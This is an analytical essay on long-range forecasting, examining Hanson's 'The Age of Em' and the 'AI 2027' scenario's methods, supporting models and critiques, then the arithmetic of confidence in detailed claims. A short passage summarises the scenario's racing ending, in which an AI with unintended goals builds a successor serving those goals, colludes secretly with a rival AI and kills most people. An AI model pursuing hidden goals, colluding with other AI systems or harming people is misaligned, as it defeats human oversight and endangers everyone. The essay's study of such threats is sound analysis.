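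Hanson also prefers broad, qualitative work to formal models. According to the proposal, he found that looking quickly at many possible consequences gave the most insight for the effort, whereas formal models are slow and narrow. He expects models to be useful later, once someone has checked that no important basic consideration is missing. That order is sensible for a first survey, but a qualitative argument often shows the direction of a change but not its size. "Larger cities" could mean twice as large or a thousand times as large. Hanson does give numbers for wages and growth, so we can check those arguments more closely.

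### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's wage argument needs six premises:

1. Companies can copy a trained em, with all its skills, for almost nothing. (This is the defining assumption.)
2. An em can do nearly any job that a person can. (This follows from what an em is, though physical jobs also need a robot body.)
3. Factories can keep making computers for ems without the price rising much. (This is an economic assumption.)
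4. Many different ems compete for each kind of job. (This is an assumption about how many people agree to a scan. Hanson thinks that about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks would be enough.)
5. No government or cartel limits copying. (Hanson assumes this partly for simplicity, and says that strong global coordination could prevent low wages.)
6. Some capable ems will work for very little. (This is an assumption about motives, but a weak one, because a few willing ems can supply any number of copies.)

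Suppose, for illustration, that a computer able to run one em at human speed rents for $5 an hour, including power and cooling, and that programmers earn $50. An em who programs well can make a copy, rent another computer for it and gain $45 an hour. Other good programmers do the same, so the supply of programmers grows and employers offer less. Copying remains profitable until pay falls to about $5 an hour, the cost of the computer. Programmers' pay doesn't fall this way today because raising and training another human programmer takes more than twenty years.

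The result depends heavily on the premise about competition. If all the good programmers were copies of one person (a "clan", in Hanson's terms), the clan could limit its own numbers and keep the wage near $50. Even among many clans, one that is twice as productive as its nearest rival can charge almost twice as much. Hanson allows for such gaps, since he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or no more than $20 in this example.

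The argument also implies that most differences in pay would disappear. Surgeons today earn more partly because each one must train for years. If training one em surgeon costs $1 million and the clan then makes a million copies, the training adds $1 to the cost of each. Hanson therefore expects office workers and manual workers to earn about the same. Ordinary people could not live on such wages, so they would have to retire. As a group they would start out owning the whole economy and would be rich, but Hanson expects those without property, charity or state support to starve.

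He also infers that owning em slaves would bring little profit. He is right at a wage of $5 an hour, because a slave would cost as much to run as it earned. But his range includes wages of $20, at which an owner who paid only for the hardware would gain $15 an hour. The conclusion about slavery therefore holds only near the bottom of his range. The conclusion about wages is more robust because, given the six premises, it needs only supply and demand.

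### From factories to monthly doubling

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every month, which would multiply output by 2¹² = 4,096 in a year.

His reason is that factories would be able to make workers. Economists often approximate output with a formula such as Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K stands for machines and buildings and L for labour. If factories double K while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. If they can double both K and L, output doubles. The economy can then grow about as fast as factories can duplicate themselves and the computers that ems run on.

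Hanson's evidence on how long that takes comes from passages quoted on the website Econlib by Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University. It also comes from other passages in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

| Evidence | Time to duplicate |
|---|---|
| A 3D printer that makes half its own parts in three days, if the other half takes equally long | About a week |
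| The same printer, if the other half takes ten times as long | About five weeks |
| Present factories and machine shops, making machines equal in value and variety to their own | One to three months |
| Designs from the late twentieth century for systems that copy themselves almost completely | Six to twelve months |

Hanson concludes that present technology could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he expects innovation to shorten that. His estimate assumes three things that he does not establish. The first is that the duplicated equipment includes everything the economy needs, such as mines, power stations and chip factories. The slowest essential item sets the pace, and in the second row the slow half of the printer already takes 30 of the 33 days. The second is that nearly all output goes into new capacity. If ems and their human investors consume half of it, each doubling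 takes twice as long. The third is that nothing in fixed supply, such as land, becomes important.

His other argument comes from history. Farming economies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies far faster than farming ones. Hanson calculates that if the next era speeds up by a similar factor, the economy will double every week to every month. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes each earlier jump as more than a factor of fifty. A factor of exactly fifty would cut a doubling time of fifteen years to about three and a half months. A doubling time of one month requires a 180-fold jump, and one week requires a jump of nearly 800-fold. The argument rests on only two past jumps, and Hanson admits that it is a weak clue.

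Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation, scarce resources and tasks that ems do badly to hold growth back. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says the economy will never double even once a year. Hanson answers that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan replies that each increase in speed runs into further obstacles, and he gives monthly doubling a chance of one in a million at most, even if ems exist.

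The formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose that land and other fixed resources account for 10% of output. After machines and ems have doubled twelve times, output has grown by a factor of 2^10.8, or about 1,800. Each machine then produces only 44% as much as at the start, and a doubling that once took a month takes 2.3 months. Growth slows but remains very fast because the formula lets machines and labour substitute for land. If some input, such as a building permit, has no substitute, the economy can grow no faster than the supply of that input. Caplan has good reason to doubt the one-month figure, but his arguments are not strong enough to justify a figure of one in a million.

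### What supports the claims

Hanson's claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main support | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ems at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 km of each other to meet in virtual reality | Physics | Ems that put up with delays |
| Running an em twice as fast costs twice as much, up to about a million times human speed | Computer engineering | Steps in the simulation that cannot run in parallel |
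| Most wages stay within a factor of four of hardware cost | Economics | Limits on copying |
| Most ems live in a few huge cities | Economics, since virtual meetings cause no traffic | Limits on building |
| Many tasks last about an hour | Analogy, from studies of mental fatigue | A tweak that prevents fatigue |
| Most ems are 50 or older in subjective years | Analogy, from the ages at which people do their best work | Employers who want flexible minds |
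| Ems tend to be married and religious | Analogy, from studies of productive workers | Employers who select for other traits |
| Ems return to the stricter values of farming societies | History, and a theory that wealth made people more liberal | Another cause of liberal values |

The 15 km limit is easy to check. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em running a thousand times faster takes a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 km and back. This holds whoever the em is copied from. The figure of an hour comes from equally precise numbers: people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover 1% per minute of rest. But those numbers describe people today, and nobody knows how well they apply to ems. The lower half of the table depends on ems being much like the people in such studies.

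### Whom would employers copy?

Caplan doubts that ems would behave as people usually do. In his first critique, he points out that Hanson keeps inferring what ems will do from what people usually do, while also claiming that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Employers might choose humble workaholics who have little private life and never complain. In a later post for Econlib (2016), Caplan says that the whole analysis depends on this choice and that no standard academic theory predicts it. He argues that if employers copied the most "robot-like" people and enslaved them, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

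Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the parts on economics, organization and sociology. He published his comments in *Hanson's Predictions*, on his blog Bet On It, and lowered his estimate to "only 80% wrong". Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias.

| Caplan's response to 23 passages, as Hanson counts them | Passages |
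|---|---|
| Set aside, as misreadings, a quarrel over a word or no verdict | 4 |
| Agrees | 7 |
| Disagrees because ems would be robot-like | 6 |
| Disagrees for another reason | 6 |

On this count Caplan rejects 12 of 19 passages, or 63%. Hanson adds that without the robot-like ems the figure would be 31%, but this assumes that Caplan would then accept all six of those passages. If we leave them out instead, he rejects 6 of 13, or 46%. Some of the agreement is also weak, because vague claims are easy to accept and Caplan's verdict on three of the seven passages he accepts is "Very vague, but ok".

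Two of the other six disagreements, on product variety and on who holds the wealth, also come from Caplan's picture of obedient ems and rich human owners, which therefore accounts for eight of the twelve. In the remaining four, on innovation, computer security and cities, he disputes Hanson's reasoning itself. So Caplan was right that the choice of people is crucial, and Hanson was right that most of his reasoning holds up if readers grant his premises. But five pages are a small sample, and neither man could compare a passage with real events.

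Hanson and Caplan never settled what the best workers would be like. Hanson says that the most productive people today are not robot-like, and that research finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan objects that this research covers workers who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not and still built a bomb quickly. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and concluded that slaves had usually been a minority even where slavery was common. But Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) called this review "a bit too quick" and some of its statements simply wrong. Anyone who borrows standard results from many fields risks such mistakes. There are also no standard results to borrow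 for workers whom an employer can copy, because no study covers them.

The dispute also shows a problem with leaving out the transition, since on both sides' arguments the settled society depends on how it began. Caplan argues that ems would start as slaves because people would decide whom to scan and what legal rights the copies had. Hanson answers that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so volunteers would insist on good treatment before agreeing to be scanned.

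Caplan also found two details that are hard to reconcile. Hanson hopes that ems will leave retired humans their property, much as workers today leave pensioners theirs. But em society goes through many generations in one human year. Caplan estimates that if each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year is around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations. If ems live through a thousand subjective years in a human year, that is about 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%. This is still far too high for retirees to feel secure, though the calculation assumes a constant risk per generation. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope".

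### Would competition leave ems human?

Alexander liked the book very much, but he doubts that ems would stay as human as Hanson describes. Employers could give them the mental effects of stimulants without harming a body, remove their sexual desire, or take direct control of the brain's reward centres. Alexander expects this to produce workers who can think only about the task. He also notices that Hanson often relies on an assumption far from consensus science, that competition will lead ems to the best institutions, including the prediction markets Hanson has promoted for decades.

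In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander accepts almost everything within the book's main subject and disagrees only about how likely the scenario is and how good it would be. This understates the disagreement, because Alexander also disputes what would happen in the scenario. He expects ems to end up "lobotomized and drugged". If he is right, the chapters on love, friendship and religion describe workers whom competitors would soon replace.

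Hanson's answer is that human habits are useful. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and office friendships help careers. He thinks employers would rather repair such traits than remove them. But his evidence again comes from people whose minds nobody can edit, and his own premise about competition weakens his argument. One commenter on his reply pointed out that an em which did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry. When wages barely exceed the cost of hardware, ems with a saving of that size would get the work. Most of Hanson's sociology therefore depends on the premise that ems are hard to modify.

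### What Hanson claims for the details

Fitch reports that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. But Hanson claims in the book, as Alexander quotes it, that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold.

We can infer from these two figures how likely he thinks the assumptions are, though only roughly, because both are minimums. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, a 30% success rate when they hold and 10% overall would put their probability at one in three. If it still helped in 5% of situations without them, the probability would be only one in five. The bigger problem is that there is no agreed test for whether an analysis has "usefully informed" a situation, whereas a critic could score a predicted wage or doubling time.

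Hanson defends so much detail by saying that he hardly ever combines several details to infer another. A reader can reject the claim about swearing, or assume the opposite, and most of the book is unaffected. This is a good defence of the minor details, because their joint probability then matters little. It does not apply to cheap copying, strong competition, low wages and human-like ems, because most chapters depend on all four.

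### If other AI comes first

Hanson also has to assume that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, since otherwise employers would have little use for ems. He bases this on informal conversations in which AI researchers told him their own fields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, AI would cover 25–50% of the distance in a century, which is consistent with his assumption, and the whole distance in 200 to 400 years.

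Alexander criticized the estimate in 2016. He pointed out that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, yet relied on a few enthusiastic futurists for when ems would arrive. Hanson had also cited a study of farm research to argue that more funding would not speed up AI much. Alexander added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology, and that attempts to simulate even a tiny worm had mostly failed. Hanson replied only that he claimed less expertise on how likely the scenario was.

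Ten years later the premise looks wrong. The METR figures mentioned earlier show that by February 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate, while nobody has emulated a human brain. A defender could still put today's AI below "halfway", because there is no agreed scale and software is only one kind of work. But the premise is about AI when ems arrive, which by Hanson's estimate may be many decades away, and AI progress would have to almost stop until then for the premise to hold.

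If it doesn't stop, part of the wage argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on brain scans. Companies can copy other AI software cheaply too, so competition should push the price of its work towards the cost of running it, unless a few firms control the best systems. The effect on people is less certain. Hanson told Klein that ems are so similar to us that they would probably be better at nearly all jobs, but that when machines are very different from humans, each can plausibly remain better at many jobs. Human wages then depend on how many jobs still need people, as in the labour economist's example.

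The growth argument also holds, provided that AI and robots can do nearly all the work, though the same doubts about bottlenecks apply. Signal delays and heat limit any fast computer. Some effects of copying also carry over. Companies already train a language model once and run many short-lived copies of it, much as Hanson's ems make "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire.

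But much of what is distinctive in the book depends on minds being copied from people, including the clans, the workers in their subjective fifties, the marriages, the religion and the swearing. An economist could have derived most of the rest without mentioning brains, and Hanson had written a working paper in 2001 on economic growth with machine intelligence.

### The same method for ordinary software

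Hanson planned to repeat the exercise for a different kind of AI, this time assuming that human-level AI comes from steadily accumulating software tools, with no single actor in control. *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) describes the three-year grant that Open Philanthropy gave him for this work in June 2016. The grant was $264,525, later raised to $277,435 to cover teaching costs.

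In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson describes a plan to spend the first year collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how productive programmers are. In the second year he would use those models to describe AI close to human level and work out the consequences. In the third he would publish the results, possibly as a book. This time he also meant to cover the transition, because ordinary software is valuable long before it can do everything a person can. His baseline was that software would not fundamentally change, and he invited anyone who expected a change to describe it in terms that software engineers or economists would understand.

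Open Philanthropy hoped that the work would give others a model to follow, though it did not think this scenario was necessarily the most likely one. It worried mainly that advanced AI might be very different from other software. It largely is, since developers now train the leading systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand.

Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would lead to a book, but its grant page records no result, and Hanson does not seem to have published one. The closest thing is a paper by Scholl and Hanson (2019), *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, which appeared seven months after the project was due to end. It is unclear whether the grant paid for it. The paper is a statistical study of the past and contains no scenario. Scholl and Hanson took 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for what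 predicted the reported levels of automation. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation, while 25 ordinary features of jobs explained about 55%. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives as examples of these features whether equipment sets the pace of work and how much workers repeat the same tasks.

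The features that predicted automation did not change over the twenty years, though jobs gradually became more suitable for it. This fits Hanson's baseline, in which software changes slowly. But the data end in 2019, before language models were widely used at work, so the study could not test the baseline against them.

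## How is a dated, step-by-step scenario written?

Hanson skips the transition to the em economy and describes the society that follows. An author can instead start from today, write down the most plausible next few months, then the next few, and go back and revise when the story stops making sense. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 as it builds AI that can do AI research. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter dated scenario, "What 2026 looks like", which many readers thought had held up well.

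### Drafts and games

The group wrote a first period running to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say they did many times. Co-author Eli Lifland dates the first version to early 2024 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that the draft they published dates from December 2024 (Sun, 2025, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*). More than 100 people commented on it, and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had reviewed Hanson's book, rewrote it to be more engaging. Kokotajlo estimates that the work took about five people working full-time for more than half a year.

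A scenario that takes this long to write can become outdated before it is finished. In an earlier draft, California passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill failed in reality, and the published story has no meaningful AI regulation.

The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. When the draft reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped writing and played several. They considered publishing the events of one game as the story, but only borrowed ideas. In one game, players had their advanced AI build a reliable lie detector, which Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about until then. Two governments could then agree to a treaty that neither would otherwise have trusted, because they could question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking it. The president in the game also tested his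 own officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

Such discoveries are one of the authors' reasons for writing in detail. Kokotajlo made another while writing a private scenario at OpenAI, when he realized that companies that fall behind in the race have a new motive to demand safety rules. The idea reappears in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's rivals call for regulation in July 2027. The authors also think that most claims about the future of AI are too vague to check, and that dated predictions let people judge years later who was right. Lifland's further reason, which would apply equally to a false story, is that a wide audience will read a story to the end and take it more seriously than an abstract argument.

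### What the supporting forecasts did

The group published five forecasts alongside the story, on computing power, security, the goals AI might acquire, when AI could automate coding, and the speed of progress after that. Lifland told AXRP that the group only partly worked by calculating dates first and then writing a story to fit them. It did much of the computing forecast early and put the figures straight into the story. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely, though Lifland recalls giving that one a probability of only 10% or 20%.

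The two forecasts about dates were made later, when moving the story by a year or doubling its pace would have required rewriting much of it. They affected the spacing of some milestones but mostly explained the group's reasoning. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2027 when the group began writing. It had moved later by the time they published, but the story still used 2027.

### From automated coding to a committee vote

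The scenario's main chain of events depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, measured as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The scenario doesn't sort its steps by type of support, but readers can do so using its notes and forecasts.

| Date in the story | Event | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI raises the multiplier to 1.5 | Judgement |
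| January 2027 | A new system, Agent-2, raises it to 3 | Judgement |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Judgement about security; invention for the date and details |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best engineers | Quantitative model for the year; invention for the month |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 | Quantitative model of computing power |
| March 2027 | The multiplier reaches only 4, because other parts of research are still slow | Judgement |
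| August to September 2027 | The multiplier goes from 25 to 50 as AI overtakes the best human researchers | Quantitative model, with judgement for most inputs |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 has goals that OpenBrain did not intend | Judgement |
| Later in 2027 | Staff find warning signs, and someone leaks them to the New York Times | Invention |
| Later in 2027 | A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down | Invention |

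If the committee votes to keep racing, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. AI systems spread through government and industry, American and Chinese systems make a deal that secretly serves neither country, and AI uses a biological weapon in 2030. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and uses its few months' lead to develop a safer design, which works.

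The vote decides whether humanity survives, yet none of the five forecasts covers it. Sun asked about the lack of a political forecast, given how much of the story depends on politics. Kokotajlo replied that the team had consulted think-tank researchers and congressional staff in Washington, that nobody knew, and that they had gone with their best guess. He said the same about JD Vance winning the 2028 election in the story, and asked readers not to read much into it. Similarly, the authors say in a footnote that they chose a specific type of defence contract "for the sake of concreteness". These details are illustrative, but a reader who skips the footnotes cannot tell them from the ones the authors assert.

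The authors wrote the slowdown ending after the racing one, from roughly the same premises, to show how things might go well. Lifland says they also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They first tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't come up with international politics they found realistic. He agrees that the published version needs luck in several places. The two endings therefore differ in more than the vote, so comparing them does not establish that a vote to slow down would be enough.

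### How a century of research fits into a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate the time to three further milestones. For each one, they guess how long human researchers would need without AI help or more computers. They then speed up that work by the multiplier.

| Next milestone | Time for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier at the start | Median date in the model | Date in the story |
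|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI equal to the best human AI researcher, but faster | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| AI much better than the best humans at every mental task | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

At a constant multiplier of 25, the 19 years of work in the second row would take about nine months. But the multiplier rises as the AI improves. If it rises smoothly from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, the same 19 years take less than four months. The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which take about one year in the model.

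The intervals matter more than the medians here. Repeating the second row's calculation with 2.3 years and then with 380 gives a range of two weeks to six years. The story shows only one path through this range, and reaches the last milestone four months before the model's median. In December 2025 the authors added a warning to this forecast and the one on coding that both rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

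Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, disputes the first multiplier. It argues that AI companies have plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them on, so thousands of extra coders would mostly wait for experiments to finish. The reviewer expects a superhuman coder to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, whereas the model assumes 5. At a constant multiplier of 5, the first four years of work would take under ten months, but at 1.2 they would take more than three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this bottleneck by assuming that coding becomes about 100 times faster but research overall only 5 times faster. They and the reviewer disagree about how much the bottleneck limits the speedup, which nobody can measure without such a coder.

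### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website, clarifying that 2027 was their most likely single year when they published, but that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving) were later.

The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. An invented forecast shows how:

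| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | 100% |

No single year is more likely for the event than 2027, but there is a 76% chance that it comes later, and the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030.

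The real forecasts had a similar shape. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give their overall median dates for the superhuman coder as 2030 (Lifland) and 2028 (Jurkovic). Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. In all the model-based forecasts, 2027 was one of the most likely years. The authors had therefore described their position accurately, but in a supplement that far fewer people saw than the title.

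### The timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can do. In March 2025 the best AI could do software tasks that take people 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. They assume that this length doubles every 4.5 months, and give a probability of 40–45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They also disagree on the length that a superhuman coder needs. With 2,000 working hours in a year, and before various adjustments, the central figures give these waiting times:

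| Task length needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The pseudonymous critic titotal analysed this model and, as Sun summarizes it, concluded that *AI 2027* had created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the model's errors. The accelerating curve is the hardest part to defend. As in Hobbs and colleagues' accelerating case, the doubling times add up to a fixed limit, here 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, so AI reaches any required length by then. The starting point makes surprisingly little difference. If AI in March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, 900 times shorter, it would reach Jurkovic's threshold only ten months later than it otherwise would. The result depends mostly on the 10% figure, yet the original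 model included no range of uncertainty for it, although it included one for most other inputs.

Lifland accepted some of the criticism. He revised the model in May 2025, and the median from this method moved from 2027 to 2029. But he still defends the shape of the curve. He told AXRP that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would mean an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches that. He also argues that noticing errors and changing plans are useful in all long tasks, so going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. His newer model assigns about 90% probability to accelerating growth, with a wide range for its strength.

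This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why the curve should become vertical in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the approach. He had set the rate mainly by judging how much harder one task length is than another, and gave a little weight to past data. He also said that one sign he expects, a smaller drop in AI's success rate as tasks get longer, may not have appeared yet.

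The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimate when AI will master it, then add the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. At the 2024 pace of progress, their central estimates for the gaps add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, 42 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. They differ most on how long AI will take to learn to work without outside feedback, such as ready-made tests of its code. Jurkovic puts this at three months and FutureSearch at eighteen. FutureSearch explained its slower forecast in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, arguing that an AI that masters the benchmark may still be very far from a usable superhuman coder.

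A forum post, *Comments on AI 2027*, objects that forecasters have tended to find new gaps once AI closes the ones they had listed. One reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. The forecast does add time for gaps that nobody has thought of, but Lifland adds 5.5 months and FutureSearch almost 15, and neither has much basis for the figure.

The authors later found an error in their code for this method that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In their example, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87, and the error brought the median forward by about nine months. Their replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups early on.

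### A story without surprises

Even with a perfect model, a story written this way would probably date events too early. *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that a story without surprises leaves out disruptions, which delay progress more often than they speed it up. Suppose a technology needs five steps, and each most likely takes six months but has a 20% chance of taking a year longer and a 5% chance of finishing three months early. An author who picks the most likely length for every step writes a 30-month story. The average total is 41 months, and there is a 67% chance that at least one step is late.

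The forecasters' estimates fit this argument. The timelines forecast assumes no pandemic, nuclear war, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption. The forecasters also made overall estimates that allow for other influences, such as geopolitics and the economy, and these all gave later dates than their April models. Lifland's overall estimate was 2030, compared with 2027 under one method and 2028 under the other.

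Lifland agrees that the story contains too few extraordinary events. If there is a 3% chance of one each month, any given month will most likely pass without one, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. He thinks the authors should probably have included more, although critics could then have mocked each one as far-fetched. An author can't fully solve this problem, because any particular surprise is unlikely even when at least one may be likely.

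The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the scenario lacked probabilities. The supporting forecasts give probabilities for the dates, but the story gives none for the leak or the vote. Inference Magazine makes a related complaint, that the concrete story hides how unsure the forecasters were. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for making the coder cheap and fast enough runs from one month to four years. Kokotajlo accepts that this exact story is extremely unlikely, but expects events to resemble it broadly.

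He would like other people to write enough alternatives to form a tree of possible futures. A contest for such scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, mostly poor. His group has since written more scenarios itself. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, AI 2040 describes what the group thinks should happen instead.

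### Comparing scenarios in a workshop

Before *AI 2027*, Lifland and others ran a scenario-writing workshop. According to the *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* materials, each participant first wrote a scenario with five stages leading from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, participants then read one another's scenarios and estimated, for example, what their median date for superintelligence would be if they saw a scenario come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chance that humanity loses control and the chance of a good future.

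These questions can show why two people's dates differ. Suppose Ana's median for superintelligence is 2030 and Ben's is 2045. In the second stage of Ana's scenario, AI writes nearly all software by 2027. If Ben says seeing this happen would move his median to 2031, he mostly agrees with Ana about what follows, and they should discuss whether AI will get that far by 2027. If his median would move only to 2043, they disagree about whether automated coding leads quickly to superintelligence, and better evidence about coding would do little to resolve that.

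Nearly all of the 23 respondents to the feedback survey said the workshop was a good use of their time, but they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they had already been meaning to do. Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, later helped run a version that dropped the questions about one another's scenarios and added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks. The organizers thought that dropping the questions was an improvement, but that seven benchmarks were too many for the time available. The survey measured whether people liked the exercise, not whether the questions helped them find their disagreements or improved their forecasts.

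## How does confidence fall as detail is added?

Kokotajlo can consistently believe that *AI 2027* is extremely unlikely as written but broadly right, because detail lowers confidence in two ways that have to be calculated differently. An author can broaden a scenario by adding separate claims, such as a wage, an election result and the price of land, or deepen it by adding steps that depend on earlier ones, such as lower wages leading to a new tax that decides the election.

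### Ten claims at 80%

Suppose the labour economist's scenario for 2045 contains ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, meaning that learning that one is true doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On average, though, eight are true. There is a 68% chance that at least eight are true, and a 97% chance that at least six are.

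The average stays at eight however the claims are related, but the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 80%.

| How the claims are related | All ten true | At least eight true | Average number true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true or all false together | 80% | 80% | 8 |
| Independent | 11% | 68% | 8 |
| Exactly two always false | 0% | 100% | 8 |

The result in the last row would occur, for example, if there were five equally likely futures and a different pair of the ten claims failed in each. Each claim would then hold in four of the five futures, but no future would contain all ten.

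The probability that all the claims are true can be no higher than the probability of the least likely claim. It can be no lower than 100% minus the sum of each claim's chance of being false, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. If ten claims each have a 20% chance of being false, the sum is 200%, so every possible future could contain at least one false claim. If each claim were 95% likely, the sum would be 50%, and the whole set would have at least an even chance of being true, however the claims are correlated.

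Claims in a real scenario often share a premise, which makes them more likely to be true together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that machines become cheap, and each of ten claims is 95% likely if they do and 20% likely if they don't. Each claim is still 80% likely overall, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. But the chance that all ten are true is now 48%, compared with 11% if the claims were independent. The claims also tend to be wrong together, since only two of the ten are true on average if machines stay expensive.

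Almost any detailed scenario can be criticized as improbable, because the joint probability of its details is low. An author can accept this criticism with little damage to the work, as Hanson does. To argue that most of the details are wrong, a critic has to examine the individual claims, as Caplan tried to do with *The Age of Em*.

Even a count of errors after the event can mislead when claims share a premise. If the economist's ten claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of coming true, five or fewer would come true only 3% of the time, so a result that poor would suggest that 80% was too high. With the shared premise, the chance is about 20%, and the economist may have made a single mistake, about the cost of machines, that affects eight of the claims.

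### Along a chain

A simple model of depth is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer matches the one before it with probability *p*. Here the questions are whether machines become cheap, whether most human jobs disappear, whether income tax collapses, and whether the government taxes machines instead. If the economist knows the first answer, how confident can she be that the last one matches it?

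Let *m*ₙ be the probability of a match after *n* links. The next answer can match the start in two ways. Either the current answer matches and the link works, or the current answer doesn't match and the link fails, which flips it back:

*m*ₙ₊₁ = *p* × *m*ₙ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*ₙ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives *m*ₙ₊₁ − ½ = (2*p* − 1) × (*m*ₙ − ½). Each link therefore multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 2*p* − 1. A match is certain at the start of the chain, so the probability of a match after *n* links is ½ + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ/2.

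| Links | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
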